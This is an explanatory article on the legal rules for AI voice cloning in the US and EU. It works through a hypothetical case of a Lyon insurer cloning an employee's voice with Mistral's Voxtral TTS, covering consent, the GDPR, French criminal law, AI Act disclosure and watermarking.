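The US has no single federal law on synthetic voices. In February 2024, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. A company that makes automated calls with Voxtral TTS therefore generally needs the recipient's prior consent, whether it uses a clone or a preset voice. Recipients can sue for $500 per illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. The rule doesn't apply when a customer calls a support line that an AI agent answers.

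A Federal Trade Commission rule from April 2024 prohibits impersonating businesses and government agencies. The commission had proposed extending it to the impersonation of individuals, which would cover scams that use a relative's cloned voice. General fraud laws already prohibit these scams, so the extension would mainly make it easier for the commission to seek penalties and refunds.

Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's voice, whether recorded or imitated. It also allows claims against anyone who offers a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice without authorisation. That purpose would be hard to prove for Voxtral TTS, which has many legitimate uses. California and New York restrict vague contracts that let an employer replace a performer with a digital copy.

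In July 2025, a federal judge let voice actors proceed with claims against Lovo under New York's civil-rights and consumer-protection laws, but dismissed their trademark claims and most of their copyright claims. Copyright protects a particular recording, and a clone that speaks new sentences might not copy any part of it.

The NO FAKES Act, a bill that members of Congress reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone in the US a federal right over digital copies of their voice and appearance. Platforms would have to remove unauthorised copies after a complaint, and the bill would create liability for products designed primarily to make them. Its supporters want one rule for the whole country, while critics fear that platforms would remove parody and news reporting to avoid lawsuits.

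### A French firm clones an employee's voice

Suppose an insurer in Lyon plans to use Mistral's hosted service to build a support-line agent that speaks in the voice of Claire, an employee customers already know.

Mistral's terms require Claire's explicit consent. Her recording is also personal data, so the firm needs a legal basis for using it under the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law. Consent must be freely given, which is hard to show when an employer asks, because Claire may worry about refusing. The firm should offer to use a preset voice instead and make clear that refusing has no consequences. A written agreement should specify which calls the clone will handle, for how long, and what Claire receives.

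Under French criminal law, sharing AI-generated audio of a person's voice without their consent is an offence unless it is obvious or expressly stated that the audio is AI-generated. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine, rising to two years and €45,000 if the audio is published online.

Claire records 5 to 25 seconds of speech, and the firm saves it as a voice. Anyone with the right access to the firm's Mistral account can download the sample or generate new sentences with the voice. The firm should therefore limit access to a few people and keep a record of what they generate.

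An insurer that builds a voice agent and puts it into use under its own name is both a provider and a deployer under the AI Act. It has to tell callers that they are talking to an AI no later than the first interaction, in a form that older callers and people with disabilities can understand.

The clone may also count as a deepfake, because it resembles a real person and could seem authentic. The firm can cover both disclosure duties in one sentence, such as "I'm an AI assistant, and my voice is a copy of our colleague Claire's." If the software also infers callers' emotions from their voices, the firm has to disclose that separately.

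Mistral generates the speech, so it is the obvious company to add a watermark. But the insurer may share the duty to mark the audio because it provides the finished agent. It should get written confirmation of how Mistral marks the audio and test whether the mark survives a phone call. A mark stored only in metadata would be lost as soon as the audio entered the phone network.

Under the GDPR, Claire must be able to withdraw her consent as easily as she gave it. The firm can delete her saved voice through Mistral's API and switch to a preset one, but it must also find the original recording and any copies on its own computers. If the whole phone system depends on her voice, she may feel unable to withdraw, so the firm needs a replacement ready before the first call.
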